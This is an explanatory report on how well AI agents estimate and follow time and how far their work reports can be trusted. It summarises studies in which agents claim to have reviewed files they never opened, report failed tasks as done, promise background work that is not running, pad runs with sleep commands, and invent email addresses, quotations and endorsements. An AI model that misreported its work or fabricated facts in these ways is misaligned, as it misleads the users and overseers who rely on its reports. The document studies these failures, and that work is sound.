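| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | – |

According to figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas the half-life model predicts about a third. So an agent with a headline figure of nearly five hours may achieve even an 80% success rate only on tasks shorter than half an hour.

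The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very rough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and the model solved nearly all the tasks it had. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding.

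The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The horizons' doubling rate is much more certain, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

An analyst can't use these figures to predict how the 50-state task will go. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results automatically. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Horizons may also differ within one field. In OpenAI's internal research, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but on 25% of tasks writing code to run finished models.

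If a person needs three minutes to find each figure in the 50-state task, collecting all 200 takes ten hours. METR would count this as a three-minute task done 200 times, not a ten-hour task, because several people could easily share the work. Each step should therefore be easy for a model with a 12-hour horizon, but the horizon doesn't measure whether the model will get all 200 right.

How long a task takes a person is an uneven measure of how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take people rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks.

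AI agents look less capable in tests on real work than the horizons suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of its employees.

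## Do agents know how long their work takes?

Because METR's time horizons are in human time, they don't show how long the agent itself needs, which might be ten minutes for work that would take an analyst ten hours. Someone who delegates the 50-state task could ask three questions about the agent's own time:

- Forecasting: how long will the task take?
- Recall: how long did it take?
- Duration-following: can the agent work for a set time, such as an hour?

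*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the same agents on all three questions and found that doing well on one didn't mean doing well on the others. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but when the researchers asked it to work for a set time, it was typically off by a factor of only 1.18.

### Measuring the error

These figures are deviation factors. For each run, divide the estimate by the actual time, or the actual time by the estimate, whichever gives the larger number. An estimate of twice the actual time and one of half the actual time then both count as 2. The deviation factor is the geometric mean of these numbers over all runs:

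deviation factor = geometric mean of max(estimate / actual, actual / estimate)

To get the geometric mean of three numbers, multiply them and take the cube root. Suppose an agent makes forecasts for three data tasks:

| Task | Forecast | Actual time | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 (too high) |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 (too low) |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 1 (exact) |

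The product is 8 and its cube root is 2, so the forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2. Perfect forecasts would score 1.

The deviation factor measures the size of the errors but not their direction. The geometric mean of estimate / actual alone measures the direction, because it lets high and low estimates cancel out. Here it is the cube root of 4 × 0.5 × 1, or 1.26, so the forecasts are about 26% too high on average.

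### Forecasts

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug, summarising a document or writing a haiku, and asked them before each task to forecast how many seconds it would take. The tasks typically took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too high and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too high.

The study's headline result, that forecasts were 4 to 7 times too high, holds only for these two OpenAI models. More than half of the forecasts from the other two, the small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, were too low, and their forecasts had no significant relationship to how long the tasks took.

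Garikaparthi then tested whether the models could tell which of two tasks would take longer. They were nearly always right about random pairs, but did about as well as guessing on 26 pairs chosen to be difficult. GPT-5 was right about only 2 of the 11 pairs in which the harder-looking task finished sooner, which suggests that it judged time by apparent difficulty. But in four of those 11 pairs the times differed by less than a second, so the mistakes would seldom matter in practice. The result for random pairs is more useful to an analyst who only needs to know which of two jobs will take longer.

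Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models on longer tasks. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, covering coding, science questions, computer use, document editing and research. Only 18 of the tasks come from AssistantBench, which tests time-consuming web research, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

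Each agent made its forecast in one session and did the task in another, without a time limit. The second session measured the agent's natural runtime, which is how long it takes when nobody sets a duration.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median natural runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Average direction | Deviation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 times too high | 2.6 |
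| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 times too high | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | About 3 times too high | 3.8 |

The forecasts did increase with the length of the task. When one task took ten times as long as another, Fable and Sol typically forecast that it would take about eight times as long, and Astra forecast 13 times. Sol's main problem was a consistent overestimate, so dividing its forecasts by three would improve them. That wouldn't work for Fable, whose forecasts were sometimes too long and sometimes too short. If Fable forecast 30 minutes for the 50-state task, with a typical error the task would actually take 12 or 78 minutes.

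Some of this error may be unavoidable, because the researchers compared each forecast with a single run, and the time an agent takes on the same task can vary considerably between runs.

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a bias that psychologists call the planning fallacy.

A forecast can also be right by accident. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forecast about an hour and a half for most of them. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its runs averaged 85 minutes. GPT-5.5's forecasts averaged 72 minutes, but its runs averaged only 17.5 minutes. Neither model distinguished much between long and short jobs, since the forecast rose by a factor of only about 1.6 when a program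 took ten times as long to rebuild.

In another of these experiments, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol forecast how long they would take, first from the request alone, then with the program's documentation, and then after trying the program out. The extra information didn't consistently reduce either model's errors, and it led Sol to forecast longer times. An analyst may therefore gain little by letting an agent open the statistics agency's website before asking it for a forecast.

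### Estimates after the work

An agent has more information about how long a task takes once it has finished, provided its transcript contains times. Garikaparthi gave the models no timing information and asked how long they had just taken. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that took 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that took 19.

The largest errors came from six longer tasks in which the two OpenAI models worked as agents with tools. For one of these, a data analysis, both models forecast about four minutes. GPT-5 finished in 41 seconds but afterwards estimated that it had taken about three minutes. GPT-4o ran for more than ten minutes and failed, then estimated that it had taken about 30 seconds. On a task to tidy up old code, GPT-5's estimate was 28 times too high and GPT-4o's was roughly 100 times too low.

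Garikaparthi says the forecasts for these six tasks were off by a factor of 5 to 10. That is true of five of GPT-5's six forecasts but none of GPT-4o's, four of which were within a factor of 2.5. The results show that very large errors happen, but six tasks are too few to estimate how often.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested recall by taking away information step by step. They took each agent's finished runs of 23 tasks and asked how long each run had taken, under five conditions:

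1. The agent continues the session and has a tool that reports the elapsed time.
2. It continues the session with only its usual tools.
3. It continues the session without any tools.
4. The model sees a replayed transcript outside its harness.
5. The model sees the transcript without timestamps or other time cues.

With the elapsed-time tool, the agents' estimates were almost exact. They changed little across the next three conditions, so the agents didn't need a clock as long as they could read their own transcripts. Removing the time cues made the estimates much less accurate. Sol's deviation factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Astra's and Fable's rose to around 2.6, which was 2.5 times as high as before for Astra and 1.9 times for Fable.

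Transcripts usually contain plenty of evidence about time. A tool's output may include its running time, such as 2.34 seconds, a list of files shows when the agent created each one, and every log entry has a timestamp. When the researchers asked agents how long they had worked, many searched their transcripts for such times.

Most of Sol's and Astra's error without time cues came from ten short science questions. On the other 13 tasks, the deviation factor was 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable. The fifth condition also removed the models' hidden reasoning, and a model that answers a science question spends most of its time reasoning. So the missing reasoning may account for part of the error, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the missing timestamps.

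In 29 of 46 cases without time cues, Astra gave no estimate of how long its work took until the researchers asked again for a best guess. When an agent has no way to tell how long it took, declining to answer is more helpful than making up a duration.

Long data tasks may cause the same problem as the fifth condition, because the summary written during compaction may well leave out when each step began and ended. Nobody has tested recall after compaction, but an agent that has lost the timestamps for its first hour of work would have to guess how long that part took.

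The number of messages and tool calls visible in a transcript can indicate how long a run took as well as the agent's own estimate does. An earlier study compared the two across 200 runs in each harness. In Claude Code, the count had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual runtime, against 0.86 for the agents' estimates. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 for the count and 0.48 for the estimates.

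### Working for a set time

For the third question, the researchers added an instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for "a full" number of minutes or hours and do the task as well as it could. Each agent did each task three times, with each requested duration typically four times the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. A few requests were for many hours, up to 60. The researchers counted a run as on time if its length was within 5% of the requested duration. The deviation factor here compares the runtime with the requested duration.

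| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Deviation factor | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Most of Astra's misses were small overruns. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of the time requested. It overran the shortest requested time in 79% of cases and stopped before the longest in 89%, typically after less than a third of that time. The requested time affected how long Fable worked much more when the task was open-ended, such as optimising a program that could always run a little faster.

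Fable had run in Claude Code and the other two in Codex, but the difference between Fable and Astra persisted when the researchers swapped their harnesses on 34 tasks. Astra stayed much closer to the requests than Fable in either harness, and Fable still ended only 1 of 98 runs on time in Codex. Astra's share of on-time runs fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code, though part of that drop may be due to a different provider.

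Fable could check a clock in all these runs, but it often did so too late. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, it thought for 10 minutes before it first checked the time, and then began to pace itself. It answered after 15 minutes.

An agent that finishes on time may have been idle for part of that time. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 on-time Astra runs on tasks that required tools. In 11, the agent was still improving the result or running a necessary job near the end. In 24, it was rechecking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, it appeared to finish and then used a sleep command to wait until the time was up. Sol did this in 3 of its 13 on-time runs on these tasks. Fable had only four on-time runs, and it was still working in all of them.

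Extra time seldom improved the result. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score stayed the same for nearly two thirds of tasks and rose for about a quarter. Many of the tasks are scored pass or fail, which can hide small improvements. In some cases, stopping early clearly hurt the result. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

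"Spend an hour checking the table" is therefore the wrong kind of instruction to give an agent. Fable might stop after ten minutes, while Astra might check the table for ten minutes and then wait for the other 50. It would be clearer to ask the agent to reopen the source for each state and record its release date. That gives the agent a condition for finishing that the analyst can check.

### Old figures and remaining budgets

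An agent also needs to know how much time has passed when a user returns to an earlier conversation. Suppose the agent looked up a state's income in March and the user asks about it again in October. The agency that publishes the figure may have revised it since, so the agent should open the page again. If the user asks again after two minutes, the agent can reuse the figure.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote conversations for 76 scenarios, from share prices, which change within seconds, to archive records, which hardly change. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should look the information up again or use what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with a clear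 answer.

The score is the average of how often the model looked something up when it should have and how often it refrained when it should have. A model that always looks things up gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often, even in cases where nothing could have changed. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces from one family of models contained a timestamp. A reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3, and additional training helped the small models the researchers tried it on.

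The study measures how models use time information, so it doesn't show whether a model can estimate its own runtime. All 18 models are now old. Still, the study shows that a model can be given the time and fail to take it into account. A user who returns to a table after a few weeks should ask the agent to fetch the figures again.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested how well agents estimate what they still need to finish a task, which in most tests meant tokens. They recorded complete runs by five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and the management of a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to each step and asked the model for the least and the most it would still need. The model could also answer that it could no longer finish.

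In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Only between 0% and 50% of their estimated ranges contained the right number. The models that completed the most tasks weren't reliably the best at estimating.

The models also recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still expected to succeed more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. On the search questions, which are the closest to web data work, three of the five models gave almost no correct warnings. Those runs lasted only two to four steps on average, so the models had little time to notice a problem.

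The warnings were still useful on other tasks. Stopping each run when the model first said it couldn't finish would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Why the studies disagree

Garikaparthi and *AgentTime* agree that leading models tend to forecast too much time. They disagree on how well models can estimate it afterwards, and *BAGEN* seems to contradict both on the direction of the forecasts. The studies differ in several ways at once:

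| Study | Models | Length of tasks | Unit | Information about time or use | Usual error in forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi | GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models | Mostly 1 to 90 seconds | Seconds | None in the main tests | Too high for the OpenAI models, too low for the open ones |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Median of 6 to 13 minutes | Minutes | Clock and timestamps during the task | Too high |
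| Lin and colleagues | Five models from early 2026 or before, including Claude Opus 4.7 | About 2 to 63 steps | Mostly tokens | A running total of what the agent had used | Too low |

Access to a clock probably explains most of the disagreement about recall. Garikaparthi's models had no record of time in the main tests and did badly, while the agents in *AgentTime* had many timestamps and did well until the researchers removed the timestamps.

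Task length is a more likely explanation for the difference in forecasts than a clock, because agents make their forecasts before the work starts. A model that expects any request to take at least half a minute will greatly overestimate a three-second task, but that minimum hardly affects its forecast for a half-hour task. An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fits this explanation, since the forecasts were more accurate for longer tasks. But the newer study also used newer models, which may account for some of the improvement.

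The conflict with *BAGEN* may arise because one forecast is in tokens and the other is in minutes. Suppose an agent expects to need 20,000 tokens and assumes that it writes 10 per second, so it forecasts about 33 minutes. If it really needs 50,000 tokens but writes 80 per second, it will finish in about ten minutes. Its forecast was then too low in tokens and too high in minutes. No study has collected both forecasts from the same agent on the same task, so this explanation remains a guess.

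Another possible reason is that Lin and colleagues mostly asked in the middle of a run, and many of those runs were failing. But this can't be the only reason, because the models also tended to underestimate when asked for a total at the start.

### Possible explanations

The most common explanation is that a language model has no internal clock. It receives text in order, but the order doesn't show whether two words are a second or an hour apart. The recall experiments support this explanation fairly well. But the models tested by Cheng and colleagues had timestamps and mostly failed to use them, so missing information isn't the whole problem.

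There is also no fixed speed that a model could learn. Garikaparthi points out that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one computer and 20 on another. Some companies offer the same model at several speeds. An agent's runtime also depends on how quickly websites respond, which can change from day to day.

A second explanation is that models learn durations from people. Their training text contains many project plans and other accounts of how long human work takes, but few accounts of how long a model takes. A model might therefore forecast minutes for a task that it finishes in seconds. The overestimates fit this idea, but nobody has tested it directly by training a model on different durations.

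Models do distinguish between their own time and a person's, but they may not make the difference large enough. In 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", a frontier AI agent or a skilled human professional. Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding one large program, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes for a person.

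A third explanation is that the question doesn't make clear whose time the user means. In that experiment, naming a person instead of the agent changed the answers by a factor of three or four, while replacing "complete" with "finish" changed them by only about 10%. Unclear wording could therefore cause large errors in everyday use. If an agent includes "data collection: two days" in a project plan, it may mean two days for a human team. But both studies of forecasts asked explicitly how long the task would take "you", and most of the leading models' forecasts were still too high.

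We know least about why some agents follow requested durations so well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that companies may have rewarded this during training, and that timestamped tool calls in the training data may have taught models how long common steps take. Their experiments don't test either idea. The harness swap shows only that most of the difference between Fable and Astra comes from the models.

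### Promises of work in the background

A wrong time estimate does little harm if the agent is working, but it is worse when a chatbot promises a result in a few hours and no work is in progress.

TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how one of the site's editors gave ChatGPT nine photos of printed tables, with about 250 entries, and asked for a spreadsheet. ChatGPT agreed and said that its next message would contain the download link. An hour later nothing had arrived. The editor asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT replied, "About 2–3 hours". The next day there was still no spreadsheet, and ChatGPT said that it couldn't work between messages. The editor eventually had it transcribe one page at a time.

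Users have reported similar cases on OpenAI's forum. In the thread *Simulations and GPT lies about its capabilities and wastes weeks with promises*, one user says GPT-4o promised to run simulations in 10 to 20 days. It sent progress updates and preliminary results, and supposedly spent more than a week double-checking them. After nearly a month, it said it couldn't run the simulations at all. Another user lists missed deadlines in October 2024, beginning with an estimate of 24 to 48 hours for website text.

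The promised times range from seconds to days. In *ChatGPT can't give me a timeframe properly*, a user reports that ChatGPT estimated 30–45 seconds remaining. Three hours later it still said under a minute, and after two days it had produced very little. *Incorrectly Claims to Generate Physical Documents* reports that ChatGPT promised a Word file within an hour, but the file never appeared. In *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT?*, it said it would send an update when a design was ready. Ten minutes later it admitted that it hadn't started, then said such work usually took it "a few hours to a day".

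Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence* reports that ChatGPT's voice mode said it had started a ten-minute timer, but the timer never went off. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said fixing this will take a year.

These are individual complaints, and several are about older versions of ChatGPT, so they don't show how common the problem is today. The problem has a simple technical cause. If the model writes "I'll have the spreadsheet ready in two hours" and calls no tool, that message ends the run, and no more work happens until the user writes again.

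The chatbot's explanation may be wrong too. ChatGPT first told the TechRadar editor that asking about the time had "paused the build", which implied that a build had been running. It later admitted that it couldn't do hours of work between messages. An invented progress update can also lead to invented hours in a work report, for example if an agent says it spent three hours on the 50 states when the session lasted 14 minutes.

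Some products, such as ChatGPT Work, can work for hours. OpenAI's guide for developers describes a background mode in which the software starts a long task and the developer can check its status over time. Other products stop much sooner. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026), automated tasks in the agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes in 2025. An agent's promise to keep working can therefore be true in one product and false in another, depending on whether the software has a running task. The user can check this without asking the model.

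### Reading the harness's clock

A session's start and end times show how long an agent worked. In *AgentTime*, the official timer ran outside the agent's working environment, so the agent couldn't see or change it. An analyst can do much the same by noting when the request went out and when the answer came back. A transcript with timestamps, if the product keeps one, is better because it also shows how long each step took. A sleep command shows that the agent was waiting, but a long gap between steps doesn't prove that it was idle, since it may have been reasoning.

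Users can check whether anything is running by looking for a stop button or a task status. One participant in the forum thread about the simulations says that if there is no stop button, there is nothing to stop. This rule works for an ordinary chat. For a background task, the product should have a list or page that shows its status.

Earlier runs are a better guide to how long a task will take than the agent's guess. Garikaparthi advises developers to record how long each type of task takes and look up the times later. Someone without such records can run a small trial. If the agent takes three minutes to collect the figures for five states, all 50 should take around half an hour if it works through them one by one, or much less if it can download a single table. It is less reliable to tell the agent how far off its last forecast was. When Garikaparthi tried this with GPT-5, its average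 overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, but the tasks also changed, and individual forecasts were still 2 to 4 times off.

Developers can best enforce a firm deadline in the harness, because a request in the prompt may have little effect. The harness can stop the run at a time limit and report the elapsed time to the agent as it works. An analyst using a finished product may only be able to set an alarm and press the stop button. If the agent has been saving its figures in the spreadsheet along the way, the analyst will still have the figures for the states it completed.

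The session clock doesn't show how much time the analyst saved, which people also tend to misjudge. To work that out, the analyst should also record the time spent on the request, the checks and the corrections.

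## Can an agent's report of its own work be trusted?

An agent's work report, its own account of what it did and found, is a poor guide to how much of the work it did. In the most direct test, agents left files unread in about two thirds of their reviews, and four out of five of those incomplete reviews misled the user about the unread files. This matters for the 50-state task because the analyst delegates it to avoid watching every step, and may read only the work report before using the ranking. Most of the evidence comes from coding and file review, with a little from open-ended work on the web.

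### Three ways to report unfinished work

Take again the agent that reopened the source page for only 12 of the 50 states. If the analyst had asked it to check them all, it could report this in three ways:

| Kind of report | Example |
|---|---|
| Overclaim | "I checked all 50 states against the source." |
| Silent omission | "The ranking is finished, and Florida is fourth." |
| Honest admission | "I checked 12 states. The other 38 still need checking." |

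An overclaim is a statement that the agent's transcript contradicts, whatever the agent intended. In a silent omission, the agent makes no false statement but does not mention work it left undone, so most readers would assume it had done everything they asked. In an honest admission, the agent discloses what it did not do.

None of these shows whether the figures are right. A table can be perfect or full of errors whether or not the agent describes it truthfully. The agent can also overclaim about anything else in the transcript, including how long it worked.

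### Files that agents never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents overclaim. Its test, OverclaimBench, appeared in September 2026 and has five file-review tasks. Depending on the task, the agent has to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, look for security problems in a billing service, review a company's server configuration files, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release.

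The researchers made sure an agent could do all the work. The files for each task fit in every model's context window, and nothing stopped the agent from opening them. The prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so it had an obvious place to mention any gaps.

Eight commercial models ran in their own companies' programming tools, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is lenient, since a 500-line file could count as touched when the agent had seen only one line of it. Another model compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of files it had touched.

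Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an overclaim and 27.5% with a silent omission, so 80.4% misled the user. The agent admitted the gap in the other 19.6%. The table gives the results for the commercial models:

| Model | Touched every file | Honest admission | Silent omission | Overclaim | Misleading, among incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
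| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |

The four open models were in the same range, at 65% to 85%. Stronger models in the Claude and GPT families were no more likely than weaker ones to disclose a gap. Grok 4.6 rarely made a false statement about its coverage, but it usually did not mention the gap. Checking its reports only for false statements would therefore have missed most of the problem.

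Even when agents touched every file, they saw less than half of the lines in 17.8% of runs. Agents overclaimed about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it, which means many of the overclaims were off by more than a file or two.

To find out whether the gaps mattered, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each task:

| Kind of run | Planted defects that the agent missed |
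|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Silent omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Honest admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have covered every file missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that did touch every file. The misses came from unread lines, not from the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't. Runs in which the agent admitted skipping files missed the most, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hardest to find. But a user who reads such an admission knows that someone still has to check the remaining files, while a user who reads a false claim of full coverage has no reason to check.

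Smyth and colleagues used only five tasks, which they designed to require a thorough review of many files, with evidence spread across several of them. Simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% and 80.4% figures apply to long, tedious reviews, not to everything agents do. An agent that has to open 50 separate state pages faces a similar task, while one that downloads a single table for all 50 states has little to skip. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

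*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a similar case from ordinary use. According to Russell, a user gave Claude Code 80 files and told it to flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11. This second-hand anecdote can't show how common such cases are.

### Reports from real coding sessions

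In November 2026, Yang, He and colleagues published *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, a study of reports that agents had given to real developers. They took one report from each of a random sample of logged coding sessions and compared its claims with the records of the work. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

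"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" because it also covers claims that go beyond what the records establish. If the agent writes that all the incomes come from the newest release and the transcript doesn't show whether they do, the claim is unfaithful even if it is true. One researcher labelled the reports and a second verified the labels.

To see what kinds of claim go wrong, the researchers also collected cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had then admitted the problem. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. Some claims fit more than one:

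- Overstated success (69.3%): the agent claimed that the work was complete, or that something worked, when it wasn't or didn't.
- Misreported observations (13.3%): the agent got a number, an action or the result of a check wrong.
- Faulty technical explanations (12.4%): the agent presented a guess about a cause as established, or stated a false rule.
- Misattributed evidence (8.3%): the agent had a genuine result, but it belonged to a different object or version.

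Agents had usually done some real work in these cases. One merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. In the 50-state task, the agent might similarly correct Ohio's income in a new copy of the workbook while the analyst keeps using the old one.

Another agent raised a program's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The search page still requested only 100, so the change had no effect. A third agent uploaded a repair to a website and reported that the site was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the previous version. An agent could make the same mistake by checking yesterday's workbook and reporting that today's has no errors.

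Once a user had challenged a claim, sorting out the problem took 4.3 further user turns on average, with a median of three. The agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools, with a median of 5.6 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading, thinking and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. The figures cover only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so they leave out unnoticed false claims, which add no turns but may do much more harm later.

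*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, making this the third most common complaint, after breaking an explicit instruction and misreading what the developer wanted. In more than a quarter of the misreporting cases, the agent had also broken an instruction. For example, it reported meeting a condition that it visibly hadn't met.

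The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It also leaves out false reports that developers believed, since they had no reason to complain about them. Yang and colleagues avoided that problem by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. But their two results aren't fully independent of Tang's, because they took their challenged cases from Tang's collection and both studies use the SWE-chat logs. Nearly 95% of the responses that Tang and colleagues analysed in those logs came from Claude models, so the 37.24% may mostly reflect how Claude models behave.

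Developers complained less often overall between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of their complaints were about agents misreporting their work. This growing share may partly reflect a change in which tools the developers used. When Tang and colleagues analyzed agents in code editors and agents in command-line tools separately, the increase was no longer statistically significant in either group.

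### Failed tasks that the agent reports as done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) looked at a related problem called false success, in which the agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it failed. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the airline's database contains no refund. Unlike the studies above, which check the agent's claim against the steps it took, this one checks the claim against the result of the work.

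Advani examined 9,876 runs by agents built on eight models in tau2-bench, a test that simulates customer-service requests. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They falsely claimed success in about 36% of these, acknowledged the failure in 44% and left it unclear in the rest. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of false claims, at 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest, at 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to include arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

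These are shares of failed runs, and most runs succeeded. False success occurred in 616 of all 9,876 runs, or about 6%. For someone reading an agent's report, the share of success claims that are false is more useful. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, that share was about 12% in the airline and retail tasks.

In the telecom tasks, false success made up only 3% of failures. The simulated customer in these tasks could check the state of the system independently, for instance by looking at the phone, which may have discouraged false claims or given the agent better information. Advani doesn't claim that this caused the difference, because only the telecom tasks worked this way and they also differed from the others in other ways.

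A second test, AppWorld, simulates personal apps for e-mail, payments, music and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent records "success" or "fail" in a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The agents often looked up a lot of information, changed nothing and then declared the task complete. That pattern is still relevant, although the 75.8% figure is mainly of historical interest because the models were from the time of GPT-4o.

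### Invented facts in open-ended web work

The AI Village project gives agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat, and sets them goals such as reducing poverty or building an audience. Its tasks are closer to ordinary web work than those in the coding studies, but it is a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes four Claude models that had built a tool to help people find out which benefits they can claim. Over two weeks, the models tried to send about 300 e-mails to charities and games journalists. They invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen e-mails reached anyone, and most of the e-mails contained false statements. One charity, Heifer International, declined twice.

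Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it. Claude Opus 4.1 later wrote in e-mails that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world, although Opus 4.1 had itself received one of the two rejections. The agents also made up quotations from teachers and player numbers when they promoted a puzzle game, even though they had no misleading message from another agent to repeat.

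When OpenAI's o3 couldn't find information it needed, it often made up a plausible placeholder and later treated it as real. Tekofsky thinks this happened because o3 lost the record of where the data came from when its memory was compressed. An agent in the 50-state task might likewise mistake a made-up test figure for a real one after its memory is compressed, and report that it collected all 200 figures.

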